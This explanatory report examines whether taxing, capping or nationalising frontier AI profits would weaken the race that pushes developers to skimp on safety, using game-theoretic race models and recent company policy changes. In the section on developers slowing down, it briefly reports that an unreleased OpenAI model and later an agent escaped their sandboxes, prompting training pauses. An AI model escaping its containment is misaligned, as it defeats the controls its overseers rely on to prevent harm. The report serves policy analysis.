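# Taxing or nationalising advanced AI to reduce the incentive to cut safety corners

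## What is the proposal?

Some economists and AI policy researchers have proposed that governments tax the most advanced AI very heavily, or take it into public ownership, so that the companies building it have less reason to cut corners on safety. They argue that a company has less reason to rush if it would keep little of the gain from winning the race. Most people who want to tax AI companies have other reasons, usually lost jobs or the fortunes that AI is creating, but propose measures that look similar. Those measures may or may not also make companies more careful.

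### A race that rewards carelessness

The proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task.

Suppose two couriers drive across a city to the same customer, who will pay £100 to whichever arrives first and nothing to the other. Each can save a minute by running a red light. A courier who stops at every light will lose the fare to one who doesn't, so before long both are running them. This is a race, a contest in which the prize for being first, here £100, is so large that each competitor gives up safety for speed. The danger to pedestrians, who get none of the money, is what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. The couriers therefore ignore it. Now suppose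 the customer pays £55 to the first courier and £45 to the second. The customer spends as much as before and running a light still saves a minute, but arriving first now earns a courier only £10 more than arriving second, instead of £100 more.

For an AI developer (a company or state body that builds the most capable systems), the prize is the profit, market share and power it gains by winning. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. They built the model for AI but thought it would fit other technological races with a large advantage to finishing first. Each team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The fewer precautions the winner has taken, the more likely a disaster is. This race is harsher than the couriers' race because a disaster wipes out the winner's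 gain too. The teams still skimp on precautions, because a less careful rival might otherwise get there first.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes government approval of the most advanced models, attributes dangerous competition mainly to the "massive projected reward" for reaching valuable general AI before anyone else. Externalities make this worse, because any large-scale harm would spread across whole populations while developers took most of the rewards. A developer may therefore be careless because rivals are close behind, because the harm from its mistakes would fall on others, or both. Shrinking the reward would weaken the rivalry. Economists' usual answer to an externality is a corrective (or Pigouvian) tax, which equals the harm an activity does to others, so that whoever causes the harm pays for it.

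### Where the idea came from

Wim Naudé, an economist at Maastricht University, and Nicola Dimitri of the University of Siena first worked out the proposal in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, a 2018 discussion paper that a journal published in revised form in 2020. In an earlier model, Armstrong and colleagues had found that the danger usually falls when fewer teams compete and when teams mind less about losing to one another, but they had left open how governments could bring about either change. Naudé and Dimitri took up that problem and asked whether AI should be "taxed and/or nationalized". Using a model of a contest in which the losers also pay for taking part, they recommended taxing the winning system at a higher rate the less friendly to humanity it turns out to be. They also wanted public bodies to buy AI from developers on conditions that favour safety.

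Both recommendations target the pay-off, since a tax lowers what the winner keeps and a government purchase can raise what the runner-up gets. In *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI* (2019), a World Economic Forum article for general readers, Naudé wrote that governments could offer to buy a less-than-best version of the AI as a "second prize", which would stop the race from being winner-takes-all.

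In the same article, Naudé wrote that a high enough tax "would essentially mean the nationalisation of the super-AI", and that fear of losing their product to the state would discourage private firms from cutting corners. A 100% tax on profit is financially equivalent to nationalisation, since it leaves the owner with nothing of value. But the company would still decide what to build, how long to test it and when to release it for as long as it stayed in business, while nationalisation would transfer those decisions to the state.

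All of this was hypothetical at the time. Naudé and Dimitri, in *'Artificial general intelligence', economic development and public policy*, called AGI both a "still far-off dream" and "a real super-intelligence", using AGI and super-intelligence to mean the same thing. In 2019, Naudé thought that very few groups, if any, were investing in building it. By July 2026, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

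### From a profit tax to a state project

A government has a good deal of room between leaving the prize alone and abolishing it. In rough order of strength, its options are these:

| Measure | What the state takes | Who keeps the money | Who makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit tax | A share of each year's profit | The company, after tax | The company |
| Windfall tax | A high share of profit above a very high threshold | The company keeps its ordinary profit and the untaxed part of the windfall | The company |
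| Equity tax | A payment in the company's own shares | Existing shareholders, with the state or a public fund now among them | The company, with the state voting if its shares carry votes |
| Minority state stake | Less than half the shares, by purchase, gift or bargain | Mostly private shareholders | Private shareholders, plus whatever say the deal gives the state |
| Majority ownership | More than half the shares | Mostly the state | The state, through the board it elects |
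| Single state project | Everything | The state | Officials |

The order is only rough because taking a larger share of the profits does not always give the government more control. A 90% profit tax takes more of the profits than a 60% shareholding does, but it leaves every decision with the company. The equity tax is also hard to place, because it is a way of acquiring a stake, and the tax rate determines the size of that stake.

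*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the most detailed schedule for windfall profits, in the form of a voluntary pledge. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profit so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce it. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In the paper's worked example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy stands at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars), owes about $488 billion, which is just under a tenth of its profit. The company would keep the rest of the profit and remain in control of all its decisions.

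A profit tax takes a share of a company's earnings in each year that it has any. An equity tax takes shares in the company, which carry a claim on all later earnings and usually some votes. Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill would claim half the stock of the largest American AI companies. He described the stock as "far more valuable" than the profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Holding half the shares is normally enough to block a shareholder vote but not quite enough to win one alone.

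What the state gains from a smaller stake depends largely on the terms. The US government agreed in August 2025 to take a stake in the chipmaker Intel, now put at 9.9%. According to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat or governance rights, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The state gained financially (Axios put the rise in the shares at nearly 400% by July 2026) but got very little control. OpenAI has since floated giving the government 5% of itself, in the hope that other AI companies would do the same. Private owners would keep the other 95% of the company's gains. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* noted that 5% was the smallest figure yet in the debate over public ownership of AI.

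The state can also take over a company's decisions without taking its money or shares. The White House did this when it held up OpenAI's releases, and release decisions matter a good deal for safety. If such control spread to most of what a company does, while its owners kept some or all of their shares, the result would be soft nationalisation. A public entrant, by contrast, is a state-funded project that develops AI alongside the private companies without changing their ownership or management.

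Only a single state project would completely remove the prize for private developers, and only within one country. Rival projects abroad would continue, and Naudé counted government labs among the possible winners.

### Slowing the race, sharing the wealth, controlling the technology

People favour these measures for at least three reasons. They want to slow the AI race, share the wealth, or decide who controls the technology. Supporters often give these reasons together. Bernie Sanders gave all three in one paragraph of the statement that launched his bill, published in his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. He objected to a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" settling AI's future "with no democratic input", and wanted Americans to have "the ability to slow it down and make sure that AI benefits humanity". Opponents also group the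 reasons. Arguing against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer lists safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing as the reasons people always give for state control.

Others have been plainer about their aims. OpenAI presents its 5% as giving the public a share of the upside. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes President Trump's interest in AI shares to "a dealmaker's eye for profit". In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for full nationalisation, mainly on grounds of control. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs.

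Control in this sense differs from what Naudé, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls the control problem, which is the technical task of making sure that the AI itself has the same objectives as humanity. Developers in a hurry may neglect that task. Naudé separates it from the political problem of keeping the benefits of a superintelligence from going only to a small elite.

O'Keefe and colleagues gave four main motives for their pledge, which were to cushion people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality, keep society stable, and strengthen the norm that companies should develop AI for the common good. They did not list slowing a race, although they suggested that spreading the money across borders could ease competition between countries. One of their design rules is that a company that signs should always have an incentive to earn more. This makes sense for sharing wealth, because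 a company that stops earning has nothing to share, but slowing a race calls for nearly the opposite.

Taxes divide along similar lines. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute the costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. A tax that corrects behaviour very well may raise little money. If Naudé and Dimitri's tax led every developer to build a friendly system, the rate would be low and there would be little revenue to fund a dividend.

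Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the pledge to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues and found that it could make developers safer. They thought this surprising because the pledge's original purpose was equity. In the model, the incentive to skimp on safety comes from the gap between winning and losing. When the winner gives part of the prize to causes that the losers also value, losing hurts less, so there is less to gain by skimping. Reducing the value of the outcome by the same proportion for the winner and the losers has no effect on how careful they are. The safety benefit therefore depends on where the money goes as well as how much of it the winner gives up.

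The rest of this report judges each measure by whether it gives competing developers less incentive to trade safety for speed. Revenue and public control matter here only where they affect that incentive, and they could make it worse. Axios observed that if the government accepted a 5% stake in OpenAI, it would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of one of the company's models.

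## Does private profit push AI developers to cut safety corners?

A tax or a state takeover can weaken the incentive to hurry only if developers are hurrying for something a government can take away. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, loosened safety practices or promises in 2025 and 2026. Competition was at least part of the reason, but it is much harder to establish whether they were competing for money.

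### Shorter tests and looser promises

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, but had only days for the newer o3. People involved in the work described less thorough tests and too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

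OpenAI gave a different account four days later, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI said its models were improving more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up, and experts still did "deep dives" alongside them. Automated tests may well be quicker without being worse, but that wouldn't explain why people doing the testing thought it had become less thorough. It is possible, though, that none of them saw the whole process.

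Under the same document, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In context, this can only mean relaxing them. OpenAI presents this as a response to a changed situation and says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework singled out this clause. The condition about overall risk could still allow a good deal of relaxing, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little to the total. If every developer had such a clause, the others' safeguards would end up only a little stronger than those of the least careful developer. The clause permits OpenAI to relax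 its requirements but is not evidence that it has done so.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Since 2023, it had promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its own rules for catastrophic risks, to pause if a model was about to reach a new level of danger and the safeguards for that level were not ready, as the research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped the promise in the third version. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism. The company gave *Business Insider* two reasons, "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

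The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had become expensive. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had met the existing requirements alone and at reasonable cost. It expected later ones to be harder, and rivals were only part of the difficulty. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also cited a security standard meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, which the think tank RAND called "currently not possible", so even a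 company with no rivals would have struggled to meet it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz examines how far the company broke its word. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version, thinks specific commitments were a mistake in the first place.

Most of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly has the lead, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk or no longer believes that it is well ahead. It also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are weaker. It makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind, although it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that its policy does not cover. A promise to delay would matter most when such a rival is close, because a developer that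 pauses could then lose ground.

Competition also limits what outsiders can check. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions may be prudent, since publishing that information might speed up the race, but they leave the public to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

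Developers have also slowed down at their own expense. In August 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again from 20 September to 1 October after an agent escaped (OpenAI, November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*), this time "at a real competitive cost", in its own words (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The second pause lasted only eleven days, and both followed alarming incidents, whereas the worry about racing is mostly that developers skip precautions before anything has gone wrong. Even so, a company that cared only about winning would probably not have stopped.

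### Reasons other than money

All of this is evidence about competition, which can have motives other than profit. A developer who wants profits and one who fears a reckless rival will often act the same way, so it is hard to infer motive from behaviour. Developers' own statements are some help, but they may play down profit because a mission sounds better.

AI developers can have reasons to race that don't involve money. In May 2015, before OpenAI was founded as a non-profit, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In emails from 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever recalled Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever was also worried about how much control Musk wanted for himself. The emails came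 out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

In *Our principles* (2026), Altman hopes for "widespread flourishing" but still warns that a small group could end up holding power. By August he was worried that a few powerful companies were dominating AI, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. The head of any leading developer can say this about the others and conclude that their own company should stay ahead. Anthropic reasons similarly when it argues against pausing alone, because it treats being at the front as a condition for its safety work.

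Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries also have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Prestige and curiosity are harder to document, because few people offer them as reasons. But when Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, why he did work that he expected governments to misuse, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to Raffi Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015).

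### OpenAI's cap on profit

OpenAI's history is the closest thing to a test of whether profit matters, because the company has tried three structures. It started in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2017 Altman said, "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders," as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for keeping the non-profit in control. The *OpenAI Charter* (2018) expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to AGI first.

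In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. OpenAI said in *OpenAI LP* (2019) that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and wanted to raise the money without giving up its mission. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion. Anything above that would go to OpenAI's non-profit, which made the cap in effect a 100% windfall tax with a very high threshold.

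The cap did not visibly slow OpenAI down. The company released ChatGPT in 2022, which set off much of the present race, and GPT-4 a few months later. The cap was still in force in April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported the shorter tests and OpenAI published its clause about rivals. Altman announced the cap's removal the next month, writing in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025) that it had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong companies in the field. In October 2025 OpenAI moved to ordinary shares, with the non-profit keeping control and about a quarter of the equity. The two safety pauses came the following year, after the cap had been removed.

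This doesn't show that profit is harmless. A profit cap changes the incentive to come first only if the winner expects to exceed it, and OpenAI's cap of a hundredfold return still allowed very large profits. The cap also applied only to OpenAI, while Google and Meta kept whatever they earned. Nobody has tested a tax on every developer at a rate they expected to pay.

But investors took OpenAI's cap on returns seriously. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, the terms reduced the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The cap had threatened OpenAI's funding, even though it had no obvious effect on how carefully the company tested its models.

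### How a tax reaches founders through their investors

Even founders who don't care about money need investors, because training the most capable models takes more computing power than almost any founder can pay for. Most of those investors want a return. If they expect a tax to shrink it, they will invest less or want a larger share of the company for the same amount.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is roughly 13 years of revenue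 at the third quarter's rate. These figures come from Anthropic's securities filing, as reported by Fortune in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

Later that month Anthropic went public in the largest share offering on record. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The $81 billion would cover only about a tenth of the spending commitments.

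Investors who pay such a price for a company with an operating loss expect profits later. A profit tax would have collected little or nothing from Anthropic that quarter, but the prospect of one would have lowered the share price at once. Suppose a share is worth only the after-tax profit its owner expects, and a new tax would halve that profit. The $83 share would then sell for about $41.50, and Anthropic would have to sell about a tenth of itself, instead of about a twentieth, to raise the same $81 billion. This would directly hurt a founder who wants to be rich, and one who wants only to build AGI would still have to give up some votes, computing power or both.

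Dependence on investors may also put pressure on a company to hurry. A company with $895 billion in future bills needs its revenue to keep growing, so a long delay to a new model is a bigger problem for it than for a company with few commitments. Founders may feel this pressure even if they want little for themselves.

Investors' influence over safety has limits. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI from advertising profits, so nervous investors would have less hold over them than over Anthropic or OpenAI. A developer with less funding would mainly buy fewer chips, and its managers would still choose whether to spend less on making models more capable or on making them safe.

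### Developers ask for limits

During 2026 developers began to say openly that they wanted someone to slow the race. OpenAI was doing so by early September, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that, at a staff meeting, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Employees had resigned and former researchers had issued warnings. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, and a company in that position may lose less by pausing.

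On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a fuller proposal, under which AI labs would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and argued that without shared rules cautious labs would fall behind. Constantin pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

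They suggested perplexity as the measure, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model's uncertainty about the next word is about the same as in a choice between ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure in November and published the company's scores.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's equivalent figures, which labs rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. He agreed that developers need to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but he doubted that perplexity could serve as the limit. Perplexity measures a model after the first stage of training, when it has learned to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the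 model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan was assuming that developers would keep racing in whatever ways the limit allowed. They probably would, since the proposal doesn't change the reward for winning.

These statements are decent evidence that developers feel the pressure. Anthropic even expects its own conduct to change without that pressure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of Anthropic's research done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides up its computing power. Anthropic said it would expect these numbers to shift if labs coordinated on pace.

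They are weaker evidence of public spirit. Brockman has been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry, according to Fortune (2026). Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who helped build a model in which firms may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, notes that firms may selfishly want common rules because the rules also hold back their rivals, according to UChicago Harris (2026). Altman and Brockman also credit competition, in the same proposal, with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

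### Which motives a tax can reach

A tax directly weakens the financial motive of founders, investors and staff who hold shares. It also affects founders with other aims if they need outside capital, because it makes investors less willing to fund them. That limits what these founders can afford to build but doesn't change their reasons for hurrying.

A profit tax would take little power from someone who wants it, while an equity tax paid in voting shares, or nationalisation, would threaten that power more. Governments can't tax the credit for being first. Taxes would also do little to weaken belief in the mission, because a person who thinks AGI will cure diseases will want it just as soon at any tax rate. A national tax wouldn't weaken loyalty to a country either, and rivalry between states may make such a tax harder to pass.

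Fear of a worse winner is the most awkward case, because it is close to the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. A tax might ease this fear a little if a developer is worried about the fortune or influence a rival would gain. If the developer is worried that the rival's AI will be dangerous, taxing both companies does not help. The developer would need some assurance that the rival was also being careful, and Altman and Brockman's proposal does not provide it because nobody would check compliance.

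## Why would a smaller private prize make developers more careful?

A smaller prize makes a developer more careful only if it reduces the gain from beating a rival by a larger percentage than it reduces the loss from a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' race model can be used to work out when that happens.

### What limits the leader's precautions

In the model, each of n teams has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and its s is the chance that the AI works without causing a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.25 has a 75% chance of causing one. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk.

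A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how bad a rival's victory is for the team. A team doesn't mind who wins safely if e = 0, and minds losing to a safe rival as much as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it takes too many precautions the second team can overtake it by taking fewer. To get past a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning like that is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team values that outcome at 1 − e. It stays behind as long as

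(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, which is the highest level that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake. If its lead is at least as large as enmity, it can choose complete safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25. If enmity fell to 0.4, safety would rise to 0.5.

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, teams differ a lot in capability and skimping on safety gains them relatively little. Random draws by n teams divide the range into n + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the leader's average lead is μ/(n + 1). Dividing this by enmity gives the average safety, provided that μ is no larger than e, so that no lead is ever big enough for complete safety. The average risk of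 disaster is then

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

At e = 1 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. Halving enmity reduces these figures to 67% and 83%, so five teams with half the enmity face the same risk as two teams with full enmity. The risks are this high because these values describe a very close race between teams that hate losing. At e = 0.5 and μ = 2, which requires a longer version of the formula, the risk with two teams is about 23%. The model is useful for showing which way the risk moves and roughly by how much, but not for forecasting the risk of any real race.

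It also implies that openness about capabilities can increase risk. In the two-team example, the risk would be 75% instead of 83% if neither team knew its own capability or its rival's. This is because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front.

Governments can do little about μ, which depends mostly on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries, and reducing the number of teams by encouraging mergers. They didn't consider changing the prize.

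### Giving up part of the prize

The best-studied way of changing it is the Windfall Clause, a voluntary pledge for which O'Keefe and colleagues drew up a schedule. The idea came from Nick Bostrom, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *windfall clause*. In the version that Bova and colleagues added to the race model, the winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. How much this helps depends on w, which measures how bad the developers consider that use of the money. At w = 0 they like it as much as keeping the money, and at w = 1 they think it no better than a disaster.

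A safe win is now worth 1 − τw. The winner keeps 1 − τ of the prize and gets some satisfaction, τ(1 − w), from what the rest pays for. The losers get the same satisfaction, so they are worse off than the winner only because of the part that the winner keeps. The gap between winning and losing therefore shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. Dividing the gap by the new value of winning gives the enmity that matters for safety:

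e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

In the earlier example, where the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, a winner that gives up nothing has a safety of 0.25 if w is 0.2. If it gives up half the prize, enmity falls to about 0.44 and safety rises to 0.45. If it gives up 90%, enmity falls to about 0.10, which is less than the lead, so the winner can choose complete safety.

A smaller private prize changes the incentives of the team in second place. Without sharing, that team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at only 0.2, so it will accept a lot of danger to get ahead. When the winner gives up 90% of the private prize, those values become 0.82 and 0.74. The second team would then have to risk 0.74 to gain another 0.08, so it stops chasing, and the leader can take precautions without losing its place.

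The leader also gains from this. In this example, giving up about 79% of the prize is just enough for complete safety. It also raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.84, because a smaller prize it is sure to receive is worth more than a large one that a disaster will probably destroy. Bova and colleagues found that this often gave developers a reason to join a pledge, and a stronger reason the more dangerous the race was.

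A modest pledge has a much smaller effect. The schedule from O'Keefe and colleagues takes just under a tenth of even a $5 trillion profit. If that profit were the whole prize, safety in the race above would rise only from 0.25 to 0.27.

The other rows of this table show the same race with money that the developers like less:

| How bad developers find the use of the money (w) | Winner's safety, nothing given up | Half the prize given up | 90% given up |
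|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### When sharing changes nothing

At w = 1, the winner can give up 90% of the prize and be no safer than before. Giving up half, for example, halves what the second team would gain by overtaking, but it also halves what that team would lose if it won and caused a disaster, so its behaviour doesn't change.

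This result depends on assuming that the prize is all a developer values about a safe outcome. That may be nearly true of a company that cares only about profit, since it ends up with nothing whether the state takes all its money or a disaster ruins it. But it is hard to believe of the people who run the company. Armstrong and colleagues had in mind a disaster on the scale of human extinction, and very few people would consider a 90% tax nearly as bad.

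Suppose instead that the 0.2 a loser gets is the value of being alive in a world where the AI works, which no tax can take away. The winner gets the same 0.2, plus a prize of 0.8. If the government took half the prize and burned it, winning would be worth 0.6 and losing would still be worth 0.2. The winner's safety would rise to 0.30, or to 0.70 if the government burned 90%. These are the figures in the table for w = 0.8, so wasted money corresponds to w = e, not w = 1. On this more realistic assumption, a smaller prize makes developers more careful even if they get no benefit from the tax revenue, and more careful still if the money goes to something they value.

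Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches much the same conclusion with a newer model. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business of the same value and one also wins a prize. The earlier a lab finishes, the more likely it is to win. In the main scenario, the prize is half of the industry's total value and the risk of catastrophe is 75%, a figure that Gan took from a published scenario and does not offer as an estimate. When the prize is a quarter of the total, the risk falls to 48.7%.

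To get from a half to a quarter, a government would have to take two-thirds of the prize and nothing from the labs' ordinary businesses. If it took two-thirds of both, the labs would race exactly as before. An ordinary profit tax takes the same share of both, so it is a poor way to slow this kind of race.

### From a pledge to a tax

Bova and colleagues modelled a voluntary pledge, so treating τ as a tax rate is an inference from their work, not a finding. The arithmetic is the same if developers expect to lose the same share of the prize under a tax as under a pledge, and feel the same way about where it goes. Compulsion could change both, and it also changes who has to agree.

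The pledge in the model takes effect only if every competitor signs it, and a developer signs only if it expects to be better off. In the worked example, the leader would sign if w was at most 0.8. A tax doesn't need developers' consent, so it can reach a developer who hates how the government spends money, and it doesn't disadvantage more public-spirited companies by binding only those that volunteer. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxation might be better overall, but thought a pledge was easier to achieve because it requires persuading only companies, not political majorities.

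They also thought a pledge would be cheap if companies made it early. A company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards would take on an expected cost of about $649 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. Developers who expect enormous profits within a few years would give up far more, so they are less likely to volunteer.

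Developers probably like the spending less when it is compulsory. A company that pledges money can help to choose causes it approves of, while a taxpayer has to accept the government's choice. This matters most for rivals in other countries, because a pledge could send money abroad, but most taxes pay for spending at home, which may not benefit a foreign developer at all.

The government, rather than the winner, decides how the money from a tax is spent. The model assumes that the winner and the losers value this money equally, which is unlikely if the winner decides where it goes. The 2023 essay *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a windfall pledge would take profits from ordinary shareholders and give the chief executive control of a vast fund for favourite causes. Losing would also be worse for rival executives who own shares in many companies. They would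 normally receive a little of the winner's profit, but under the pledge they would see an opponent spend it on politics.

Suppose, in the race model, that the winner pledges half the prize to causes it chooses. It values that half as much as if it had kept the money, while the losers regard it as worthless. With the same lead and enmity as before, the winner's safety falls from 0.25 to 0.22, so this pledge is worse than none. More generally, if the winner values the donated money as its own, the pledge backfires whenever the losers mind its causes more than they mind its victory. A reader of the essay objected that the original proposal would put the money into a trust outside the company's control. The essay's author replied that no company was known to have set up a binding trust of that kind, and that managers would have a lot of say in its design. The essay's remedy was to fix the beneficiaries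 in advance, which a tax with legally fixed uses would do.

Developers also have to believe, while they are still racing, that the winner will pay the tax. Bova and colleagues noted that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge. Such a company could also resist paying a tax. If developers expect the winner to escape the tax, it doesn't reduce the prize they are racing for.

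### Where the model is too simple

Bova and colleagues left races with several winners to later research. Companies that come second in AI can still find customers, which should make losing less painful and a race safer. But each company that stays in the market has a system that might cause a disaster, so the runner-up's precautions matter too. In Gan's model, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. Halving the advantage of a head start would cut the risk from 75% to about 49%, as much as shrinking the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter. Making it easier for customers to switch to a later and safer model might therefore reduce the risk as much as a heavy tax.

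The assumption that a disaster ruins everyone equally makes a smaller prize look more effective than it would be. When enmity is zero in the model, every developer takes complete precautions because it would suffer from the disaster like everybody else. Real developers can survive accidents that hurt other people, and might skimp on safety even without a rival. Gan includes part of this problem, because each lab ignores the losses that its haste causes the other two. Removing the contest for the prize cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, while a common limit on every lab's research cuts it to 6%. When the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest achieves 69% of what the common limit would, down from 91%. Neither figure counts harm to the public, so developers would still need another reason to avoid that harm, such as regulation or a corrective tax.

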